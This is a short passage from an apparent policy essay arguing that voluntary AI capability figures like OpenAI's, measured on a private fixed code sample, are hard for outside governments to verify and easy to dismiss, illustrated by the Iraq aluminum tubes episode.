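Voluntary figures like OpenAI's take less effort to provide but are much easier to doubt. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI measured its scores on a fixed sample of its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. It also reports that the scores may miss large gains from later stages of training. A government that already suspected deception could dismiss the scores as a cover story, as American analysts did with Iraq's truthful explanation of its aluminum tubes.
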